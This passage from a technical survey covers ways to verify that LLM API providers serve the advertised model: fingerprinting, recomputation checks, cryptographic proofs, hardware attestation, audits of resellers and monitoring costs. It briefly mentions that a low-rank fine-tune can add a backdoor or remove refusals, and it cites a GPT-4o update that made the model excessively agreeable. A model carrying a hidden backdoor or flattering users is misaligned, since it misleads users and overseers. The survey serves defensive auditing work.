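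Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. The provider and the verifier multiply the model's internal values by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of values. The verifier sets a threshold for each model from honest runs, then measures the distance between the two compressed lists. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an 8-bit cache equally well, with TOPLOC's thresholds also adjusted to the model.

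| Model | Provider's GPU | Verifier's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Using different GPUs multiplied the data for Activation-DiFR by 26, but even 7.25 bytes per token is only 15 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer.

Neither kind of record proves that the approved model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the approved model over the finished text once to produce the right internal values. This could save money, since Karvonen and colleagues report that a GPU often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text, though they argue that cheating this way costs as much as honest service. Token-DiFR would detect this because the small model's tokens would not match the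 seed, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the two methods together for critical applications.

### What recomputation costs the verifier

The verifier does most of the computation for these checks because it has to run the reference model. On Llama-2-13B, the provider took 0.26 milliseconds per token to make TOPLOC's records, while validation took 81 milliseconds.

Validation takes one forward pass over the text and no gradients. Any ordinary conversation can serve as the test, so there is no need to search for sensitive prompts. For a model with eight billion weights, a pass over 300 tokens takes about 0.05 seconds at 100 trillion operations per second. By comparison, making one *ESF* prompt for a model of that size took two GPUs five minutes. The time for a pass grows with the number of weights and the length of the text, so a model with 70 billion weights takes about seven seconds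 to process 5,000 tokens at the same speed.

The verifier still needs the weights and enough GPU memory to hold them, so these methods suit open models and a company's checks on its own servers. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't use them.

Validators can reduce the computation further by checking only a random sample of answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid answers and paid penalties for invalid ones, without knowing which answers the validators would check. TOPLOC's checks ran up to 100 times as fast as the original generation. Karvonen and colleagues report only a three- to fivefold difference, perhaps because they compare the total output of a busy GPU, while the TOPLOC figure compares waiting times.

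### Proofs that need no copy of the model

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone without the weights check an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights as a hash would. For each answer, the provider then proves that the committed weights produce it from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs rely on random checks that are much faster than the original computation. Suppose the provider multiplies two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, *A* and *B*, and reports the product *C*. Recomputing *C* takes 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems extend this idea to whole networks and let the verifier work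 from commitments instead of the tables.

The provider's side takes much more computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the provider must commit to 117 billion numbers and prove 108 billion table lookups, which handle steps that simple equations can't express.

The proof also requires exact arithmetic, so the provider has to serve an integer version of the model. In Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and perplexity was 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A customer would have to approve the integer version as the reference model, because the proof does not cover the original.

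### Proving and verifying times

zkLLM showed in 2024 that such proofs were possible for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Its authors reported 803 seconds to prove one inference by the largest. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a rerun on a 7-billion-weight model took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) estimated 25.5 minutes for 32 layers and 2,048 tokens with another version of the code.

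Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The estimate multiplies the 803-second proving time by the number of tokens, but one proof can cover the whole answer because a single forward pass over the finished text processes every position.

Recent systems are much faster. Solberg measured these times for Qwen2.5-32B on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Verification ran on one CPU core, and the costs are calculated at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

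| Text | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 141 MB | 6.4 cents |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 26.8 s | 251 MB | 17.6 cents |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 40.2 s | 362 MB | 28 cents |

Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as serving the same request with the integer model. However, only 16 tokens of each test request were the answer, and the rest were prompt. The same program generates one token at a time, so it would take about 77 seconds to produce a 2,048-token answer to a 2,048-token prompt for a single user. The proof would take about 92 seconds, because proving time depends mainly on the combined length of prompt and answer. A busy GPU generates many answers at once, so the proof would still multiply the GPU time per request many times.

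Proving time grows roughly in proportion to text length up to 16,384 tokens, where attention accounts for about half the work. For very short texts, it grows less than proportionally because of a large fixed overhead. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time for small GPT-2 models by only about 1.8. Model size mattered more. With 16 tokens, proving took 104 seconds for the 124-million-weight version and 526 seconds for the 774-million-weight one, which is about five times as long for about six times the weights.

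Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 401 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. One H100 GPU processes about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 texts, or about nine seconds per 1,024-token text. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard than exact agreement.

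Solberg's proofs, unlike FlashProve's, are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg's system therefore suits auditors of open models. An auditor who already has the weights and a large enough GPU can recompute an answer in seconds, so these proofs are most useful to someone who lacks the hardware or needs evidence that others can check later.

A provider can also prove only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for randomly chosen layers and includes one run with Llama-2-70B. If a provider changed one of that model's 80 layers, a proof of eight random layers would have a 10% chance of including the changed layer. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a sampled path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds but can miss changes outside that path.

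### Auditing a sample of requests

A provider that substitutes a model to save money has to do it often, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving every answer. The provider records the model's token probabilities for each request, which takes at most about a kilobyte per token, and sends the user a commitment to them. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for evidence only after receiving the answer.

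The provider must then rerun the request at full precision with the same tokens and report how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each token. For example, if the served model gave two possible tokens 60% and 40% and the full-precision model gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. Ordinary rounding rarely produces a distance above 0.1, so an answer fails if too many of its tokens exceed that. The ranges in the table cover three sets of test questions.

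| Claimed model | Model actually used | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The same, at 16 bits | 0.017% | Under 0.001% |
| Llama 3 70B | The same, at 8 bits | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same, at 16 bits | 0.17% | Under 0.001% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same, at 8 bits | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

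Guo and colleagues estimated the false alarm rates from a statistical model of rare events, because no honest answer failed in their tests.

If the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and an audit of a dishonest answer has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 audits detect the cheating 95% of the time, however many requests the service handles. Recording the probabilities reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%, but an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one.

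The paper calls the computation needed for the audits negligible because a large service may answer billions of requests a day. At a billion requests a day, 3,000 audits that each take 400 times as long as an ordinary request add 0.12% to the total time. For a provider with a million requests a day, the same audits would take 1.2 times as long as answering all of that day's requests, so small providers would have to spread them over weeks.

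The abstract says that IMMACULATE works without trusted hardware, but the measured prototype runs the audits inside a protected environment on an Intel processor. A version that used zero-knowledge proofs instead would probably be slower.

### Proving that an update stayed within limits

A customer may allow the provider to fine-tune a model but want to limit the changes. A hash can't check those limits because any update changes it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update stayed within agreed limits without revealing the weights. The customer can limit the number of changed weights, the overall size of the change, or its rank.

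LoRA fine-tuning makes low-rank changes to a model's weights. For example, it can change a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix by adding the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix. The change then has rank at most 8, and 65,536 numbers describe it instead of 16.8 million. The proof represents these matrices as polynomials and compares them at a random point, where a change of higher rank would almost certainly fail to match.

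Shang and colleagues tested this on the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Making the proof took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The proof was 1.7 megabytes, while the full list of changes would have been 216 megabytes.

Proving time was proportional to the number of weights. The rank proof took 1.8 seconds for a table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and 115 seconds for one with 64 times as many. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights would take about 3.8 hours on one core, or less if several cores shared the tables. The provider has to run the proof once per update, and the length of prompts and answers doesn't affect how long it takes. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a real system may take longer.

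The proof that limits a change's overall size looks unreliable. It multiplies the change by 40 random lists of plus and minus ones and rejects the update if any result exceeds a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that this rejected 99.6% of changes 1.5 times the allowed size. But with the paper's formula and settings, the threshold is 4.4 times the allowed size, and a change 1.5 times the allowed size would exceed it in only about 13% of tests.

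Even a sound proof of this kind does not show that an update is harmless, because a low-rank change can add a backdoor or remove a model's refusals. The proof also covers only the committed weights, so the customer needs another check that the provider uses those weights to answer queries.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash. A remote customer can trace the signature to the hardware's manufacturer and compare the hash with the expected one. To cover the model as well, the approved software has to hash the weights when it loads them.

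NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend this protection to language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one GPU.

The provider pays for compatible hardware and loses some speed. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that loss costs 10 to 20 cents an hour per GPU. Guo and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% from another study of the same GPU, so the loss depends heavily on the software and workload.

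Most of the overhead comes from moving data in and out of the protected memory. In tests of *EnclaveX* with Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU, it was attributed to the extra copying of inputs and outputs. Larger batches and longer inputs reduce the percentage overhead because the GPU spends more time computing between transfers. A larger model should have the same effect while it fits on one GPU, but splitting it across several adds encrypted traffic between them. Switching models can also take longer than on an unprotected system. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the unprotected system swapped models faster.

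The customer only has to verify a signature and compare hashes, whatever the size of the model. This check can cover every answer from the protected machine if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the provider could forward queries to another machine.

The customer has to trust the manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to design the chips without serious flaws. The provider also has physical possession of the machine. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign a false record for any model, and the customer could not tell from the signature that the record was false.

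### One example for every check

Suppose a provider advertises a model with 32 billion weights but uses a 14-billion-weight model to answer a tenth of the requests. Each request has a 2,048-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. If a check always detects an answer from the smaller model, checking 44 randomly chosen requests reduces the chance of missing the substitution to 1%. IMMACULATE needs 46 checks because it detects 96% of such answers.

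The table assumes $2.50 per GPU-hour and 100 trillion operations per second for recomputation, and leaves out the price of the queries. The figure for the extra time TOPLOC takes the provider is for a model with 13 billion weights.

| Check | Provider's extra work per request | Verifier's work per check | Cost of detecting the substitution | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | 2.7 s on a GPU, with the weights | 8 cents | The verifier's copy of the model |
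| TOPLOC | 0.5 s and 17 KB of data | 2.7 s on a GPU, with the weights | 8 cents | The verifier's copy, and that the large model wrote the text |
| Solberg's proofs | 92 s on a GPU for each checked request | 19 s on one processor core | $2.80 | The cryptography and the published commitment |
| IMMACULATE | 0.3% less throughput, and 400 times the serving time if audited | Reading a signed result | As much time as serving 18,400 requests | Intel's protected hardware |
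| Protected GPU | 4–8% less throughput | Checking a signature and hashes | 4–8% of the cost of serving all requests | The hardware makers, and that nobody has extracted a signing key |

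## What audits of live services have found and cost

Laboratory researchers can count a test's misses and false alarms because they know which model wrote each answer. An auditor of a commercial service doesn't know this and can only establish that the service's answers differ from a reference. Audits since 2024 have found many such differences, most of which could have several causes.

### Companies that host open models

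Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited 31 endpoints at nine companies. An endpoint is an address at which a company offers one model. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the auditors could generate reference answers themselves. They asked each endpoint to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from it. For the two smaller models, they added 20 programming tasks and 20 general requests, with answers of up to 250 tokens.

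An endpoint failed a test only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy. Gao and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, ran each test ten times and counted an endpoint as different if it failed at least half the time. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed that often, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Differences showed up on the Wikipedia passages for eight of them and on the other prompts for the remaining three.

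At the most expensive endpoint, the Wikipedia test cost 14 cents, the programming test 83 cents and the general test 93 cents. All three together cost less than two cents at the cheapest endpoint.

All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass does not show that a company serves the published weights unaltered. Liang co-founded Together AI, a connection disclosed in the paper. According to the paper, none of the companies saw the results before publication.

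*One Token Is Enough* found that providers of the same model still differed in 2026. In ten of the 34 same-model pairs it compared, the providers' answers differed more than those of different models typically do. Collecting the answers for all 165 models in that study cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

### Resellers of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, but many other businesses resell access to these models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They audited eight models at each of three resellers in late 2025. Using LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of test queries, they compared each of the 24 endpoints with a collection of known models. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was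 not the advertised model. For another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the resemblance was much weaker than for the official service.

In a separate test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so most of the eleven mismatches probably reflect real differences. It is much less certain which models the resellers served instead. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high. LLMmap reports the closest match in its collection, so the resellers may have served GPT-5 with different settings, or a model outside the collection.

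In four other cases, the apparent substitute was newer or larger than the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do this.

All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, but their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had disabled or shortened the model's reasoning.

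In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through a single account. They asked 55 questions five times each, for 275 answers per model. A classifier trained on answers from the official services then used features such as correctness, length and formatting to predict whether each answer came from the advertised model.

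| Model | Answers attributed to it, official service | Gateways | Answers attributed to it, gateways | Gateways below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 47–95% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 13–97% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 55–96% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 6 | 58–97% | 3 |

Lin and colleagues did not set a pass mark. At an arbitrary pass mark of 80%, 12 of the 31 combinations of gateway and model would fail. A hidden instruction that changes the formatting could also confuse the classifier, so a gateway that scored 48% did not necessarily send half its queries to another model.

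The GPT-4o billing test cost $2.27 at official prices. Eight gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 8% more and another 63% more. In a 25-turn conversation, the official GPT-4o reproduced earlier details in all five runs, while one gateway failed to in most. That gateway may have used a weaker model or discarded the start of the conversation to save tokens.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. For each model they asked 27 questions five times, or 135 queries. Nine resellers differed from the official service in accuracy on at least one model. These were seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about 7% of the time, so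 this is weak evidence that cheap resellers are worse.

Wu and colleagues repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. Nine differed from the official service in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second. One reseller's GPT-6 Astra matched the official version in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, which suggests that some queries went to an older model.

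The same check can miss a closely related substitute. In simulations, it raised an alarm only 4% of the time when the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the queries in place of Astra, and 78% of the time when Luna answered half.

### Why a difference does not establish tampering

Perplexity's Llama answers were less varied than the reference answers. A lower temperature would have this effect even with the correct weights. Gao and colleagues requested a temperature of 1, but a customer cannot tell whether the service used it.

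Extra instructions may also change the answers. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 6 out of 40 with an explicit instruction about refusals and 20 out of 40 after they removed it, though the pilot did not isolate the cause. One reseller reported about 59,500 more input tokens per query than the official service. Its answers mentioned disabled tools, so the reseller probably added a coding program's instructions to each question. Customers might reasonably object to these additions, but they do not involve a different model.

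Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a model's developer may also update the weights, safety filters, instructions or serving software without changing the model's public name. The developer may try a new version on some users first, or serve different versions in different countries.

They measured how often such configurations vary at OpenAI, which returned an identifier for the system behind each answer. For two months they sent the same request from one account with fixed settings, 11,600 times for each of six model names, and received between 37 and 223 different identifiers per name. Four of the names were dated versions, which many researchers treat as fixed, yet the most common identifier for each of these accounted for at most 19% of answers. These results make the idea of a single unchanging "official version"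 hard to defend. However, a new identifier does not prove that the weights or the answers have changed, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the identifier covers.

Hardware and serving software can change a model's text even when the weights are identical. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on an A100 GPU. On an H100, it was 50% with one serving program and 56% with another. A service that always returns the most likely word would therefore answer "no" on the A100 and "yes" on the H100 with the second program.

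They ran three models on 30 combinations of serving program, attention software and GPU, and trained classifiers to identify each component from the models' answers. At temperature zero, 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components every time. The table gives the average accuracy at higher temperatures, with 50 answers per prompt.

| Component | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 | Random guessing |
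|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 80% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention software | 71% | 46% | 17% |
| GPU type | 78% | 58% | 33% |

Rounding differences between hardware and software setups are a particular problem for integrity fingerprints, because a prompt that responds to tiny changes in the weights is likely to respond to rounding as well. An honest provider could fail a check after switching to new GPUs. A customer who has the weights can reduce this risk by running candidate prompts on several kinds of hardware and software and discarding those whose answers change. This requires only forward passes, but it may remove some of the most sensitive prompts.

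### False alarms across thousands of endpoints

Suppose an organization tests 5,000 endpoints every day, and 50 of them have really changed. The table shows a typical day with each of three tests. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates for LLMmap and MET on known models, and the rates in the top row are invented.

| Test | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
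|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter test | 1% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 45% |
| LLMmap | 3% | 95% | 149 | 48 | 24% |
| MET | 4.7% | 81% | 231 | 41 | 15% |

Even with the strictest test, most accusations would be false. With LLMmap, the organization would wrongly accuse honest providers about 54,000 times a year.

If the errors were independent, testing every flagged endpoint again would reduce LLMmap's false alarms from 149 to about four and keep 45 of its 48 correct alarms. But an honest endpoint with unusual hardware or settings may fail every time. The false alarm rate of *API-TAIL* reached 6.9% on one honest service, so daily tests would flag that service about 25 times a year.

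To average one false accusation a year, the organization would need a false alarm rate of about one in 1.8 million. For a test that compares answer frequencies and detects 95% of changes, reaching that rate takes only about four times as many queries as reaching 5%. More queries reduce errors due to chance but also make the test more sensitive to harmless differences, so the organization still has to set the threshold above the differences it will accept.

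### Checks by the model's developer

Developers of open models have reason to test other companies' services, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, presented a public test to help customers compare hosts. The test's successor, Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores, a significant portion of which were caused by incorrect sampling settings.

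The Kimi vendor verifier first checks the host's settings. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, it sends short requests with forbidden values, such as the wrong temperature, and checks that the host rejects them. It also checks that the host accepts the correct values. This takes very little computation, but a host with altered weights can still pass.

The verifier then runs several benchmarks. A five-minute test of how well the model reads text in images reveals basic faults, and another benchmark checks how the host prepares images. A tool-use test checks whether the model calls external programs at the right times and in the right format. The most demanding test that outsiders can run uses competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem and up to 98,304 tokens per attempt. Such long answers can reveal cache errors and quantization damage that don't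 show up in short answers. With 30 problems, this test could produce up to 94 million tokens. Moonshot AI also runs a coding benchmark but has not released it, because it depends on a protected environment for running programs.

The whole evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each. At $2 per GPU-hour, those 240 GPU-hours would cost $480. This is reasonable for a host about to launch a new model, but far too much for an hourly check. The benchmarks also measure a model's quality rather than its identity, so a model with a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact would pass.

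Moonshot AI gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch, and plans to publish a continuing comparison of their results. It also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the companies it ranks.

### Open and closed models

Anyone may run a reference copy of an open model, but few can afford to run the largest ones. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. At two bytes per weight, a copy would need 5.6 terabytes of memory, or 59 H20 cards. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $118 an hour, or about $1 million a year. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce this to 15 cards and $30 an hour, but the auditor would then have to allow for differences between the compressed copy and the original.

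An auditor does not always need to keep the reference model running. For MET, the auditor can rent the hardware briefly, record the reference answers and reuse them until the next version. RUT and *API-TAIL* need the reference model to score every new answer, but the auditor could save a week's answers and score them together, and would then learn about a change up to a week late.

An outsider can compare a reseller of a closed model with the official service, but has no reference for checking the official service itself. Gao and colleagues suggest using the official service's own earlier answers as the reference. This method detects only changes over time and can't distinguish a routine update from tampering.

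An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A suitable daily check could have detected the change, but a monthly check would probably have missed it. An outsider could not have identified the cause from the answers alone.

The official service, which auditors use as the reference for checking resellers, also varies. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, the official GPT-6 Astra's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% across collections, so they collected new official answers for each round. This roughly doubles the number of queries needed to check one reseller, but an auditor can use the same official answers for many resellers tested on the same day.

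### The yearly cost of hourly monitoring

The table's annual estimates multiply published prices by 8,760 for hourly checks and by 365 for daily checks. The estimate for *One Token Is Enough* uses its average price of about a hundredth of a cent per query. The estimates for *API-TAIL* include GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

| Check | Service | Cost per check | Hourly for a year | Daily for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
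| *One Token Is Enough*, 120 queries | Average of 165 models | 1.3 cents | $110 | $5 |
| *API-TAIL*, lowest cost | Open model, short answers | 9 cents | $790 | $33 |
| *API-TAIL*, highest cost | Open model, long answers | 49 cents | $4,280 | $178 |
| MET, Wikipedia passages | Most expensive Llama endpoint in 2024 | 14 cents | $1,230 | $51 |
| KBF | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 cents | $2,100 | $88 |
| KBF | GPT-6 Astra | 67 cents | $5,870 | $245 |
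| Lin and colleagues' billing test | GPT-4o | $2.27 | $19,900 | $829 |

These checks differ in what they can detect, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. KBF costs far more than *One Token Is Enough* but raised no false alarms in its tests, and investigating one false alarm could easily cost more than a year of daily queries. Most of the cost of *API-TAIL* is GPU time, and buying answers from an inexpensive open model can cost less than scoring them.

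Optimized prompts would cost even less to use. At a hundredth of a cent per query, an hourly five-query *ESF* check would cost about $5 a year. For a model with eight billion weights, making 25 candidate prompts and keeping the best five would add about $8 for each new version. None of the audits described here used such prompts, and making them for a closed model requires the developer's help.

For most customers, daily checks are probably enough. They detect a lasting change within a day or two, at a twenty-fourth of the cost of hourly checks. They are much slower to catch a provider that switches models only when demand is high. If the provider uses a substitute for four hours a day, a daily check at a random time has a one in six chance of falling in that period. Even with a perfect test, daily checks would take 26 days to have a 99% chance of catching the provider, while hourly checks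 would catch it on the first day.
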